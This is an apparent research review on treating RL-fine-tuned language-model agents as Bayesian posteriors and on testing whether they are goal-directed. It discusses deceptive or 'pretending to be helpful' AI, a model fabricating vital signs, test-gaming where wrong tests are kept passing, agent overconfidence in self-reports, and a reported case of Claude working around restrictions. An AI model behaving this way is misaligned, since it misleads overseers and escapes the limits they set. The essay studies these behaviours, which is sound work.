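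In the tool example, calling is worth 0.5 and the state has a soft value of 0.28, so the progress advantage of calling is 0.22, whether the call then yields a reward of 2 or 0. A reward of 2 is the sum of 0.28 for the starting state, 0.22 for the decision and 1.5 for good luck. A reward of 0 has the same first two parts and −0.5 for bad luck. The log ratio measures only the 0.22 for the decision, so it doesn't depend on the outcome of the call.

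Oh and colleagues tested the score on five benchmarks: BFCLv4 (tool calls over several turns), WebShop (online shopping), AgentDojo (office and banking tasks), τ²-bench (customer service) and Who&When (failed runs by teams of agents). On the first four, each model made eight attempts per task and the program kept the one with the best score. The table compares the success rate of the kept attempts with the average over all eight and with greedy decoding, in which the model always picks its most probable token.

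| Benchmark | Gemma4-4B: average | Greedy | Chosen | Qwen3.5-9B: average | Greedy | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCLv4 | 17.5 | 19.0 | 19.0 | 38.5 | 42.5 | 42.5 |
| WebShop | 41.6 | 32.0 | 45.0 | 26.4 | 21.0 | 42.0 |
| AgentDojo | 38.8 | 48.5 | 43.3 | 89.0 | 94.8 | 91.8 |
| τ²-bench, airline | 34.5 | 34.0 | 48.0 | 64.8 | 60.0 | 72.0 |
| All four | 33.1 | 33.4 | 38.8 | 54.7 | 54.6 | 62.1 |

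Choosing an attempt by its score always beat choosing one at random, but on BFCLv4 and AgentDojo, a single greedy attempt would have done at least as well as choosing by score.

The score also helped predict which customer service runs would succeed. For four models on the airline tasks, a successful run scored higher than a failed one 72 to 87 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. There were only 50 tasks, and Oh and colleagues don't claim statistical significance in general. On the retail tasks the range was 66 to 72 per cent, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, acting as a judge, did better than the score for three of the four models. On Who&When, the step with the lowest score was often the decisive mistake, and on one half of the benchmark the method did about as well as a model trained to find such mistakes.

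These figures use the best of 25 ways of combining token scores in each setting. With one fixed way per application, the method still ranked first among eight methods for choosing attempts and second for predicting success, behind the Claude judge.

The theory assumes that training has converged, so that the public model is close to the optimum of its objective. Oh and colleagues concede that this assumption is "barely falsifiable", because companies rarely publish their full training settings. The evidence that common algorithms miss the posterior makes it doubtful. For most of the models, the reference was the public base checkpoint, which may not be the model from which reinforcement learning started, so the log ratio may include the effects of supervised fine-tuning.

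Oh and colleagues extend the result to algorithms that clip updates but have no KL penalty. Their proof assumes that the policy's probabilities stay within the clipping range of the reference model's, but in practice clipping limits each update and not the total change. Even where the proof applies, it shows only that the policy stays close to the reference model. That closeness doesn't make the log ratio an advantage for the reward used in training.

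As with single answers, almost any trained policy is optimal for some reward, so the equation also can't show that the reward is one anyone cares about. The benchmark results are better evidence that it is.

Oh and colleagues ran a more informative, controlled experiment in which the true reference was known. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on two puzzle games, then used the score to choose among 128 attempts at each of 64 new puzzles. In Sokoban, where moves always have the intended effect, they chose a successful attempt every time when they used the true reference, but beat random choice by only 4.1 percentage points when they used the base checkpoint as the reference. In FrozenLake, where the intended move succeeds 80 per cent of the time, they did better than random choice with every reference they tried but fell far short of choosing a successful attempt every time, as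 one would expect when the score leaves out luck.

### Rewards that arrive only at the end

How close an agent comes to the best reachable policy depends partly on whether training produces successful runs. The reward often comes only after the last turn. In the terminal experiments, the 8-billion-parameter model often solved the task in fewer than 15 per cent of its attempts. If an agent has a 2 per cent chance of solving a task, there is a 72 per cent chance that all 16 attempts in a group fail, in which case GRPO gets no training signal from that group.

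*A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Ammanabrolu, 2025) compares rewards for an 8-billion-parameter model that repairs software. The model scored 4 per cent before training. After training, it scored 4.2 per cent when rewarded only for repairs that passed every test, and 22 per cent when rewarded for the share of tests passed. Replacing the real tests with ones written by GPT-4.1 gave a score of 9.3 per cent.

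Part of this gain may come from the measure, because the study scored these repairs by the share of tests passed. It also used only 25 test problems. Switching from the all-or-nothing reward to the graded one changes the target posterior as well as making it easier to reach. At β = 0.1, the graded reward gives a repair that passes nine tests out of ten about 8,100 times the weight of one that passes none, while the all-or-nothing reward gives them the same weight.

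More frequent rewards don't always help. In simple text adventures, the same study's agent succeeded 41 per cent of the time after proximal policy optimisation with a reward only at the end. It succeeded 29 per cent of the time, no better than before training, when rewards came about every three steps, and 58 per cent of the time when they came at almost every step.

A late reward also makes it hard to tell which turn deserves credit. GRPO gives every token in a run the same advantage, so a useless search gets as much credit as the one that found the answer. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found in *Turn-PPO* that GRPO often collapsed abruptly on shopping and puzzle tasks, especially when the model reasoned at length. They had more success with proximal policy optimisation, using a network that estimates the value of the transcript at each turn.

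Other comparisons disagree on which algorithm is better. Wang and Ammanabrolu's 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 88 per cent on small text games with proximal policy optimisation and 18 per cent with GRPO. On the science tasks in *EPO* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a 7-billion-parameter model reached 38.4 per cent with proximal policy optimisation and 81.6 per cent with GRPO. The penalised objective doesn't depend on the algorithm, so differences this large are hard to explain if both methods come close to the same optimum.

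### How random the agent stays

For single answers, the usual worry is that training removes too much randomness. In tasks with more than 30 turns and one final reward, Xu and colleagues instead saw the policy's entropy swing up and down under proximal policy optimisation while the reward stagnated.

Researchers first tried rewarding randomness more in an agent's early turns, when it should explore, and less in later ones. This hardly changed the entropy of early or late turns, because the same parameters control every turn. They then penalised entropy that strayed too far from its average earlier in training. With this penalty, success on the science tasks rose from 38.4 to 96.8 per cent for proximal policy optimisation, but only from 81.6 to 83.8 per cent for GRPO, so the larger gain came where the original method was doing badly. Because the penalty depends on the history of the training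 run, the optimum of the resulting objective isn't the usual posterior.

An agent can be too certain in a particular situation even when its average entropy seems high enough. *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (Dupty, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that repeated an invalid action until they ran out of steps, or went back and forth between a fridge and a microwave. The paper's method subtracts a small amount of reward whenever an observation repeats one from earlier in the same run. This penalty changes the target distribution, as a graded reward does. The paper reports higher success rates and fewer invalid or repeated actions in household and shopping tasks.

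### How much depends on the starting policy

A good starting policy can replace a great deal of reinforcement learning. Wang and Ammanabrolu trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 60 worked solutions to small text games and then on 400 reinforcement learning episodes, and it succeeded 85 per cent of the time. A model trained by reinforcement learning alone needed 5,000 episodes to reach 88 per cent. On harder games that neither model had practised, the first model succeeded 59 per cent of the time and the second 12 per cent. Most of the first model's success came from imitation, since training on 100 worked solutions without any reinforcement learning gave 95 per cent on the small games and 55 per cent on the harder ones.

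The wrong starting policy can be worse than none. When the same researchers trained a model on household tasks and then used reinforcement learning on text adventures, the policy quickly collapsed. Training can reinforce only the runs it samples, and the first runs come from the starting policy.

Two starting policies with similar scores can also lead to different results. Zhang and colleagues trained one 8-billion-parameter model only to imitate actions and another to predict observations as well. Their pass@16 scores were 24.7 and 22.5 per cent. The same GRPO training then lowered the first model's score to 23.6 and raised the second's to 27.0. The second model stayed closer to its starting point and kept more randomness in command details such as file paths and options. Its pass@1 was slightly lower, at 11.0 per cent against 12.3, and the difference in pass@16 is a little under two standard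 errors. If the effect is real, a benchmark score does not fully describe an agent's prior.

### Optimistic forecasts and risky choices

None of these training studies reports how far its agents ended up from the best reachable policy. Measuring that would require a known reference model, a fixed β and an environment with known odds. FrozenLake would be a good place to start, because it is small enough for a program to compute the best policy exactly.

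In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), agents estimated after finishing a task whether they had succeeded. One Gemini agent put its success rate at 77 per cent when it was 22 per cent. In *BAGEN* (2026), agents estimated partway through a task how much more of their budget they would need. In all 20 combinations of model and environment, they guessed too low more often than too high, and weaker models were more optimistic.

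Neither study traces this overconfidence to training on successful runs, so they don't establish that the optimism bias causes it. An agent can also be overconfident without seeking risk, for example if it overrates its chances with every tool equally and still chooses the best one. Another agent might know the odds exactly and gamble anyway. These forecasts therefore don't show whether deployed agents seek risk, which would have to be judged from their choices.

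The earlier test, which widens a gamble's spread while keeping its average fixed, would also work with two tools. One tool always gives a reward of 0.5, and the other gives a variable reward with the same average. If the reference model uses both equally and β = 1, the best reachable policy does too. The transcript posterior gives the variable tool a probability of 61 per cent if its reward is 2 a quarter of the time, and 91 per cent if its reward is 5 a tenth of the time.

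## How to judge whether a posterior describes a goal-directed agent

A tester can measure how an agent treats gambles without learning whether it chooses actions for the sake of their outcomes. Some supporters of the posterior view thought it was relevant to that question too. Korbak and colleagues concluded in a paper that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning, and Korbak repeated the argument in a blog post based on it. In the post, Korbak distinguished policies, which are meant to pick the best action, from generative models, which are meant to capture a varied range of texts, and classed language models as generative models. Several alignment researchers disagreed in the comments.

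### The forum debate

Paul Christiano, who helped develop training on human feedback, liked the separation between choosing a target and approximating it. But he thought the best action is usually not random, so a model should give whatever output looks best given its beliefs. He made an exception for when users draw several answers from a model that can't remember its earlier attempts.

A problem's right answer might be A with probability 60 per cent and B with probability 40 per cent, with a checker that can recognise it. A model that answers A twice then succeeds 60 per cent of the time. A model that draws two answers independently with those same probabilities succeeds 76 per cent of the time, which is the best a model without memory can do. A model that remembers trying A can try B next, so it always succeeds and needs no randomness. Christiano's preferred solution was to reward the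 model for solving the problem given that its earlier tries had failed. He regarded closeness to web text as a stopgap. He was interested in the KL penalty mainly because it keeps the model exploring and slows changes to the policy enough for the reward model to keep up.

Another commenter disagreed with him about feedback, arguing that people may never be able to give good feedback on whether a model is telling the truth about something difficult. If so, keeping the model close to existing data protects against optimising for bad feedback. If the aim is to predict the world well, staying close to the data does more than protect against bad feedback, because the feedback then only selects a conditional distribution from a predictor.

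Korbak gave Christiano a similar answer. He argued that web text may already roughly match human preferences, so developers might only need to adjust a model trained on it a little, and the reward model would only have to be right about texts resembling web text. Dividing the work this way is reasonable, but it depends on how small the adjustment is. The note-writing model learned to invent vital signs even though it was trained with a KL-derived objective throughout.

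Robert Kirk asked whether any of this applies to a model that queries a search engine or talks to a person. Such a model needs a good policy because much of the transcript comes from the search engine or the person, and he expected the systems that most need aligning to work this way. In a follow-up, he distinguished collapse onto a bad output, which everyone wants to avoid, from collapse onto the best one. He argued that if variety matters in itself, the objective should include it. He suspected that the KL term was "an optimisation hack".

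Korbak granted much of this. An interactive policy is a collection of distributions, one for each situation, and each would probably collapse onto a single best action, which is arguably desirable. He thought the remaining difference was philosophical and depended on whether the developer wants a decision-maker acting in a world or a model of a probability distribution over texts. Closeness to the original text may be useful only as a means for a decision-maker, but valuable in itself for a system that answers questions from human knowledge.

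That is a sensible way to decide what to build, but it isn't evidence of what training has built, because a developer who wants a model of text may end up with a decision-maker. The randomness of a system's output doesn't show whether it has a goal either. A chess program that picks at random among equally good moves is still trying to win, while a stuck key that types the same letter forever has no goal, even though its output has zero entropy.

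### The case for conditioning a predictor

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) gives the fullest argument for wanting a model of text. It compares pretraining to learning to predict what a camera will show. The "camera" is the whole process that turns events in the world into web pages and then into filtered training text. A prompt is an observation from that camera. The model infers which hidden states of the world would make the observation likely, then predicts what the camera would show next. For example, given a record of a researcher starting a project, it could predict a record of the results a year later, which would require it to infer what happened in between.

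Hubinger and colleagues think this is the safest known way to get human-level and slightly superhuman work out of language models. Their main reason is that prediction is a simple objective, so training is more likely to produce a system that actually has that objective.

They also assume that a predictor is myopic. It makes each output the best prediction it can, and doesn't choose early outputs to make later ones easier to predict, as an agent that wanted to be accurate in the long run would. Much of the argument depends on this assumption, which is about the network, not the formula for the posterior. In Shrivastava and colleagues' experiments, terminal agents collapsed into useless but predictable commands, which gives some reason for caution. But their training combined prediction with reinforcement learning, so they don't show that pretraining alone would have this effect.

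The possibilities Hubinger and colleagues list for what a model might be include a loose collection of heuristics, a simulator of human writers, a predictive model of the world, an agent that minimises its prediction error and a deceptive agent that seeks power. They don't claim that good predictions reveal which of these a model is. They develop the case of a predictive model of the world because they find it plausible and think it offers a way to use such models safely.

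A model that only predicts can still produce the output of an agent. If the most likely author of a text is a malign AI, an accurate predictor writes what that AI would write. Hubinger and colleagues argue that we shouldn't trust such a predictor, just as we shouldn't trust a person doing their best to mimic a malign superintelligence.

The model may also explain an observation in a way the developer didn't intend. For example, a prompt might reveal that Evan Hubinger has moved away from the San Francisco Bay Area. A model with little information about him may infer that he went home to his family, while one with the information that he grew up there may infer that there was an earthquake. Similarly, a developer who conditions on a good result doesn't specify why it was good, and the model may attribute it to luck, a skilled author or a rater who is easy to please.

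### Does reinforcement learning give a conditional?

In *Interactions with other approaches*, a later part of the same work, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues call the posterior claim the "RLHF conditioning hypothesis". According to this hypothesis, training on human feedback produces a predictor that implements some conditional of the pretrained distribution, rather than some kind of agent. Korbak and colleagues' proof supports the hypothesis in the limit of perfect training with a KL penalty, but Hubinger and colleagues have several doubts about whether it is true in practice.

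A reward may not identify a single conditional. A reward of 1 when a cat is in the frame and 0 otherwise corresponds to the observation that a cat is in the frame. But a reward for helpfulness is compatible with both "This is a very helpful AI" and "This is an AI pretending to be helpful". Both AIs could earn the maximum reward throughout training and behave differently afterwards.

One proposal sets the reward to the logarithm of a person's estimated probability that an output has some property. At β = 1, the exponential undoes the logarithm, so the posterior is exactly the reference model conditioned on that person judging that the property holds. An output with an estimate of 90 per cent then gets 1.8 times the weight of one with an estimate of 50 per cent. At β = 0.1, it gets about 360 times the weight, as if ten independent judges had all said yes. This gives the reward a clear meaning,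 but the model could still satisfy the judges in more than one way.

Mode collapse is another reason to doubt that a trained model matches the posterior. Hubinger and colleagues reason that it shouldn't happen at the posterior, so the model may also depart from the posterior in other, more serious ways. GX-Chen and colleagues later found that the posterior can itself be very narrow, which weakens that inference. Narrow output alone is therefore not evidence of a mismatch, but it is evidence of one if training changes the odds between two equally rewarded answers.

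Many developers stop training early instead of using an explicit KL penalty. Hubinger and colleagues don't believe the proof covers this, though they suspect the difference may not matter much. They cite Gao and colleagues, who found that at the same KL divergence, using a KL penalty increased the reward from the learned reward model but not the true reward. They acknowledge that this finding is about reward, whereas the conditioning hypothesis is about how the model generalises. Two models with the same reward and the same KL divergence from the original model may still behave differently in a new situation.

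If the hypothesis is true, a developer who hopes that reinforcement learning will produce something other than a predictor might still get a conditioned predictor, with different risks from the ones they planned for.

### Why the bare claim excludes nothing

To test the hypothesis, we have to say what it rules out. The statement that a model is a posterior rules out almost nothing by itself. The formula behind direct preference optimisation implies that any policy $\pi$ with the same possible answers as the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is an exact posterior if the reward is $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$.

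An example from *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) shows how little we then learn about goals from the description. A mouse starts in the middle of a short corridor, sees cheese on its left or its right, and walks towards it 80 per cent of the time. The last column of the table shows how much extra reward the mouse must get from the cheese for this behaviour to be an exact posterior.

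| Assumed prior chance of walking towards the cheese | β | Extra reward for cheese |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1.39 |
| 50% | 0.1 | 0.14 |
| 80% | Any | 0 |
| 95% | 1 | −1.56 |

The same mouse can be described as liking cheese a lot, liking it slightly, not caring about it or disliking it, depending on the prior and the temperature. The formula fits a network that recites memorised text as well as it fits one that schemes to gain power. Calling a model "only" a posterior therefore doesn't show whether it is safe or dangerous.

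People have long made the same objection to calling everything a utility maximiser. For any behaviour, we can invent a utility function that gives 1 for doing whatever the system does in each situation and 0 for anything else, so even a rock lying still counts as a utility maximiser.

Some claims about utility still have content, because the utility function is specified before the behaviour it has to explain. For example, someone who says that a firm sets its prices to maximise profit has named a quantity that accountants can measure separately from the prices. They have also predicted what the firm will charge when its customers become more sensitive to price, and that prediction may turn out to be wrong.

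A claim that a model is a posterior should be tested in the same way. The reward, the reference model and β should come from the training code and the saved checkpoint, not from the finished model's behaviour, so that the model can fail the test of whether its log ratios lie on a straight line.

A claim about goals must also limit what the reward can depend on. Suppose two corridors lead to the same desk in the same time, and the delivery robot always takes the left one. A reward for turning left makes this behavior the posterior at a low enough temperature. A reward for delivering the parcel can't explain it, because the parcel arrives either way. If rewards can depend on the actions themselves, some reward will fit any behavior, so the claim again rules nothing out.

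### One posterior, two kinds of process

Suppose a model passes, and its probabilities match the posterior for a reward that someone wrote down beforehand. Is it an agent?

There is a decent argument that the posterior doesn't describe a goal-directed agent. The reference model learned to predict text, and the posterior only changes how often each answer appears. The posterior's formula contains no plan and no step that compares outcomes.

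The opposing argument concerns how those frequencies are computed. In the two-step robot example, the calculation starts with how long each door takes and works back to the corridors, so each probability depends on the action's consequences. A language model receives too many different prompts to have stored an answer for each. If it still gives the posterior's probabilities on new prompts, some part of it may be estimating which continuations lead to high reward.

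Both arguments infer too much from the formula. Imagine two robots in that building with β = 2. One computes the backward messages each morning from a current map. The other reads the resulting probabilities from a card an engineer once wrote. Each sets out north 46 per cent of the time, and no observer could distinguish them. Then a door jams, and both routes from the north end take 9 minutes. With the new map, the first robot goes north only 3 per cent of the time, while the second still does so 46 per cent of the time.

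"The robot is a posterior" can mean that its action probabilities match the posterior for one building, or that it computes the posterior for whatever building it is in. A robot of the second kind changes its actions when different ones would bring about the outcome, which makes it goal-directed in the ordinary sense. Ordinary training data can support the first, weaker claim, but supporting the second requires changing the building and observing what the robot does.

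A real network may combine habits with reasoning about consequences. It might habitually open answers with "Light" because such answers tend to score well, and also be able to predict that an unfamiliar command would delete a file it needs. Whether the posterior describes a goal-directed agent may therefore differ from task to task within one model.

A system that uses Bayesian updating can still be an agent. *A Bayesian Rule for Adaptive Control based on Causal Interventions* (2009) describes a controller that maintains a weighted mixture of candidate systems and updates the weights by Bayes' rule, treating its own past actions as interventions. The controller is designed to act, and it is as much an inference procedure as anything in the posterior view.

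The prior may also already contain goal-directed behaviour. People write text to persuade, sell, repair and deceive, and predicting them well means predicting how they would respond to an obstacle. In the table of priors for the mouse, the row with a reward of zero describes a mouse that training left unchanged, so it heads for the cheese as often as before. Closeness to the reference model limits what reinforcement learning added, but it doesn't rule out goals that the model already had. Sharpening provides similar evidence, since it improved some models' accuracy without any task reward, which suggests that the ability to favour good answers was partly there before.

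### Measuring goals from behaviour

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that we can justifiably attribute goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. Several researchers have tried to turn this criterion into a calculation.

In 2018, Orseau and colleagues judged whether a system is goal-directed by comparing two explanations of its behaviour, one treating it as an agent and the other as a mere device. MacDermott and colleagues describe the method as inferring how probable each explanation is. It models an agent as taking the best action for some utility function, apart from occasional random moves, and gives simpler utility functions more weight.

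The preference for simplicity directly answers the emptiness problem. A table that assigns one of four moves to each of 1,000 positions takes 2,000 bits to write down. If the moves all follow the shortest route to an exit, the goal "reach the exit" and the map together may explain them in far fewer bits. The artificial reward made from log ratios is as complicated as the behaviour it explains, so it doesn't shorten the description.

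*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) raises two objections to this approach. First, if a system makes only one choice between two actions, the description of its behaviour is already about as short as it can be, so attributing a goal to the system can't shorten it. Second, the method considers only what the system actually does, so a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe looks like an excellent device for stopping water.

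MacDermott and colleagues' measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), uses the posterior itself. It is defined for a chosen decision and a utility function that depends on a later outcome. For every average utility the system could achieve, the method finds the most random policy with that average. It then takes the one that best predicts the system's real behaviour, and measures how much better its predictions are than random guessing.

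Those most-random policies are the posteriors for a uniform prior, with the environment's true odds held fixed as in Levine's correction. Write $u$ for the uniform policy and $\pi^*_\beta$ for the posterior at temperature β, and average over the situations the policy meets. The measure is then

$$\mathrm{MEG}(\pi)=\max_\beta\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,u)-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*_\beta)\Big].$$

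We can score the claim that the mouse is a posterior by measuring how much closer its behaviour is to the best-fitting posterior than to the prior.

For the mouse that reaches the cheese 80 per cent of the time, with a utility of +1 for cheese and −1 for none, the best fit is at β = 1.44. That posterior gives the mouse's choices an average log probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a random guess, so the MEG is 0.19 nats. A mouse that always reaches the cheese scores 0.69 nats, the maximum for one choice between two actions. MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as the evidence for a goal-directed policy over a random one. After 20 trials, the 80 per cent mouse's behaviour is about 47 times more likely under the goal-directed policy than under the random one.

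The method has to fit β to the behaviour because the units of utility are arbitrary. If β stayed at 1, doubling the utility would improve the average log probability for the perfect mouse from −0.13 to −0.018, so a change of units alone would make the mouse appear to want cheese more. MacDermott and colleagues also prove that the score is zero for any utility the system's decisions can't affect, which excludes much of what made the bare claim empty.

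The fit allows negative temperatures, so a mouse that reliably avoids the cheese scores as high as one that reliably finds it. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that such consistency is unlikely to be an accident, and note that multiplying by a sign would separate the two cases.

A high score can still come from a habit. A mouse that follows the smell of the cheese might choose correctly 90 per cent of the time, but a mouse that always turns right can also score highly if the cheese is usually on the right.

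| How often the cheese is on the right | MEG of the mouse that follows the smell | MEG of the mouse that always goes right | How often the second mouse gets cheese |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 90% |
| 50% | 0.37 | 0 | 50% |
| 10% | 0.37 | 0.37 (−0.37 with a sign) | 10% |

With the cheese usually on the right, the two mice look equally goal-directed until the experimenter moves the cheese. A score for goal-directedness therefore applies only to the environment in which the behaviour was observed, though this doesn't refute the measure.

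Language models pose a further problem, because random guessing means choosing tokens at random. Suppose one random string in a million is a correct answer to some question. A model that answers it correctly 60 per cent of the time would score about 7.6 nats for correctness before any reinforcement learning. Replacing the uniform policy with the reference model would measure what training added, rather than how goal-directed the model is. A model whose pretraining had already made it pursue some outcome would then score zero.

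### Changing what actions do

Kenton and colleagues include the intervention in their definition of an agent, which is a system that would change its policy if it learned that its actions now had different effects. By this definition, the rock is not an agent because it wouldn't change size if the pipe were wider.

Their example is a mouse on ice that chooses to go left or right to find cheese. The cheese is on the right 90 per cent of the time. The mouse moves the way it intended 75 per cent of the time and slips the other way otherwise. It knows only these odds when it chooses. An experimenter can change the odds for the cheese, the ice or both.

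| Cheese on the right | Mouse moves as intended | Chance of cheese if it chooses right | If it chooses left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 75% | 70% | 30% |
| 10% | 75% | 30% | 70% |
| 90% | 25% | 30% | 70% |
| 10% | 25% | 70% | 30% |

Moving the cheese can't distinguish a mouse that acts to get the cheese from one that just heads for the side where the cheese usually is. Both choose right when the cheese is usually on the right, and left when it is usually on the left. Making the ice slippery enough to reverse the mouse's steps can tell them apart, because the cheese stays where it was and only the effect of the action changes. The first mouse should then choose left for cheese on the right and right for cheese on the left, while the second would choose as before.

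The mouse has to be able to find out about the change. Kenton and colleagues therefore distinguish a change that lasts for many trials, which the mouse can adapt to, from an unannounced change in a single trial. No agent could respond to the second kind, so a failure to respond doesn't show whether the mouse is an agent.

Whether a system is an agent also depends on what we include in it. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, an existing thermostat keeps working as before, so it isn't an agent by this definition. If its designers had known about the rewiring, they would have built it differently, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Kenton and colleagues say that, similarly, the training process in reinforcement learning is an agent, but the policy it produces generally isn't, because its parameters no longer change.

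That last judgement is hard to apply to language models because their parameters are fixed after training, yet they can read that a tool now works differently and act on it within the same conversation. Whether a particular model does so has to be tested.

The definition is also easy to meet. A model that switches tools when one breaks would meet it without having any aims beyond the task. Kenton and colleagues contrast their definition with a stronger account by Richard Ngo, which requires self-awareness, planning and large-scale goals, among other things. MacDermott and colleagues add that the method gives only a yes-or-no answer and requires someone to label by hand which variables describe how the world works. The two approaches combine well, since a tester can compute the graded score in each of several altered environments.

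### How to run the test on a language model

Suppose an agent has two tools, a search engine and a database, and only the search engine can answer a certain kind of question. The reference model uses the search engine 60 per cent of the time, and the trained model uses it 90 per cent of the time. Training has therefore multiplied the odds of searching by 6. The tester then swaps what the tools do, tells the agent about the swap, and counts its choices again.

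| What the trained model is doing | Predicted use of the search engine after the swap |
|---|---|
| Following a habit | 90% |
| Computing the new posterior, with the old prior | 20% |
| Maximising reward alone | Almost 0% |

The middle figure comes from dividing the prior odds by 6 instead of multiplying them. Because it depends on those odds, the tester should run the reference model on the altered task. If the notice alone lowers the reference model's use of the search engine from 60 to 40 per cent, the new posterior gives 10 per cent, not 20, and some of the adaptation came from pretraining.

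A model that doesn't switch may not have understood the notice. The tester can check by asking it, in a separate conversation, what each tool will return. A wrong prediction reveals a gap in its knowledge. If it predicts correctly and still picks the useless tool, it isn't choosing by consequences, at least on this task. The models that Sin and colleagues studied behaved this way when they listed several possible answers and then committed to one anyway. Okcu and colleagues' measurements suggest that how far a model chooses by consequences can vary within a single decision, since their model's choices lost less value, relative to its own estimate of the situation, after it reasoned.

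The opposite error is also possible. If developers trained the model on many tasks with swapped tools, it may have learned a rule for swaps, much as an engineer could give the robot a card for each door that might jam. The altered tasks should therefore be of several kinds, preferably kinds that developers have not used in training.

Another useful change is to make the action unnecessary. For example, an evaluator could tell an agent assigned to send a report that a colleague has already sent it, and let the agent confirm this. An agent whose goal is to get the report delivered has no reason to send it again, but one that imitates the steps of successful runs may still do so.

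If the model does adapt, the tester still has to find out which outcome it is adapting to preserve. Passing the tests and repairing the software usually go together in training, so the tester needs a task in which the tests are wrong. If the model keeps those tests passing while the software stays broken, the tester learns that it is preserving the test results, which could not be learned from its reward in training. Such a task would also be a first step in distinguishing Hubinger and colleagues' helpful AI from the one that pretends to be helpful.

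Finally, a tester can change who appears to be writing the text. If a model is predicting a determined engineer, it should pursue the engineer's goal less persistently when the prompt makes a careless or reluctant author more likely. If it pursues the same outcome whoever the author seems to be, the goal is less likely to belong to a predicted character. This is suggestive evidence at best, because reinforcement learning can make one character so dominant that no ordinary prompt displaces it.

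Incidents outside the laboratory rarely include such comparisons. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use, in most cases working around a restriction instead of stopping. A goal-directed system would also look for another route to a blocked outcome. The report shows that such behaviour occurs in practice, but not whether the model was pursuing the outcome or repeating a pattern of persistence that training had rewarded. Testing this would require recreating the task so that the workaround no longer achieves anything, making sure the model knows this, and seeing whether it still tries the workaround.
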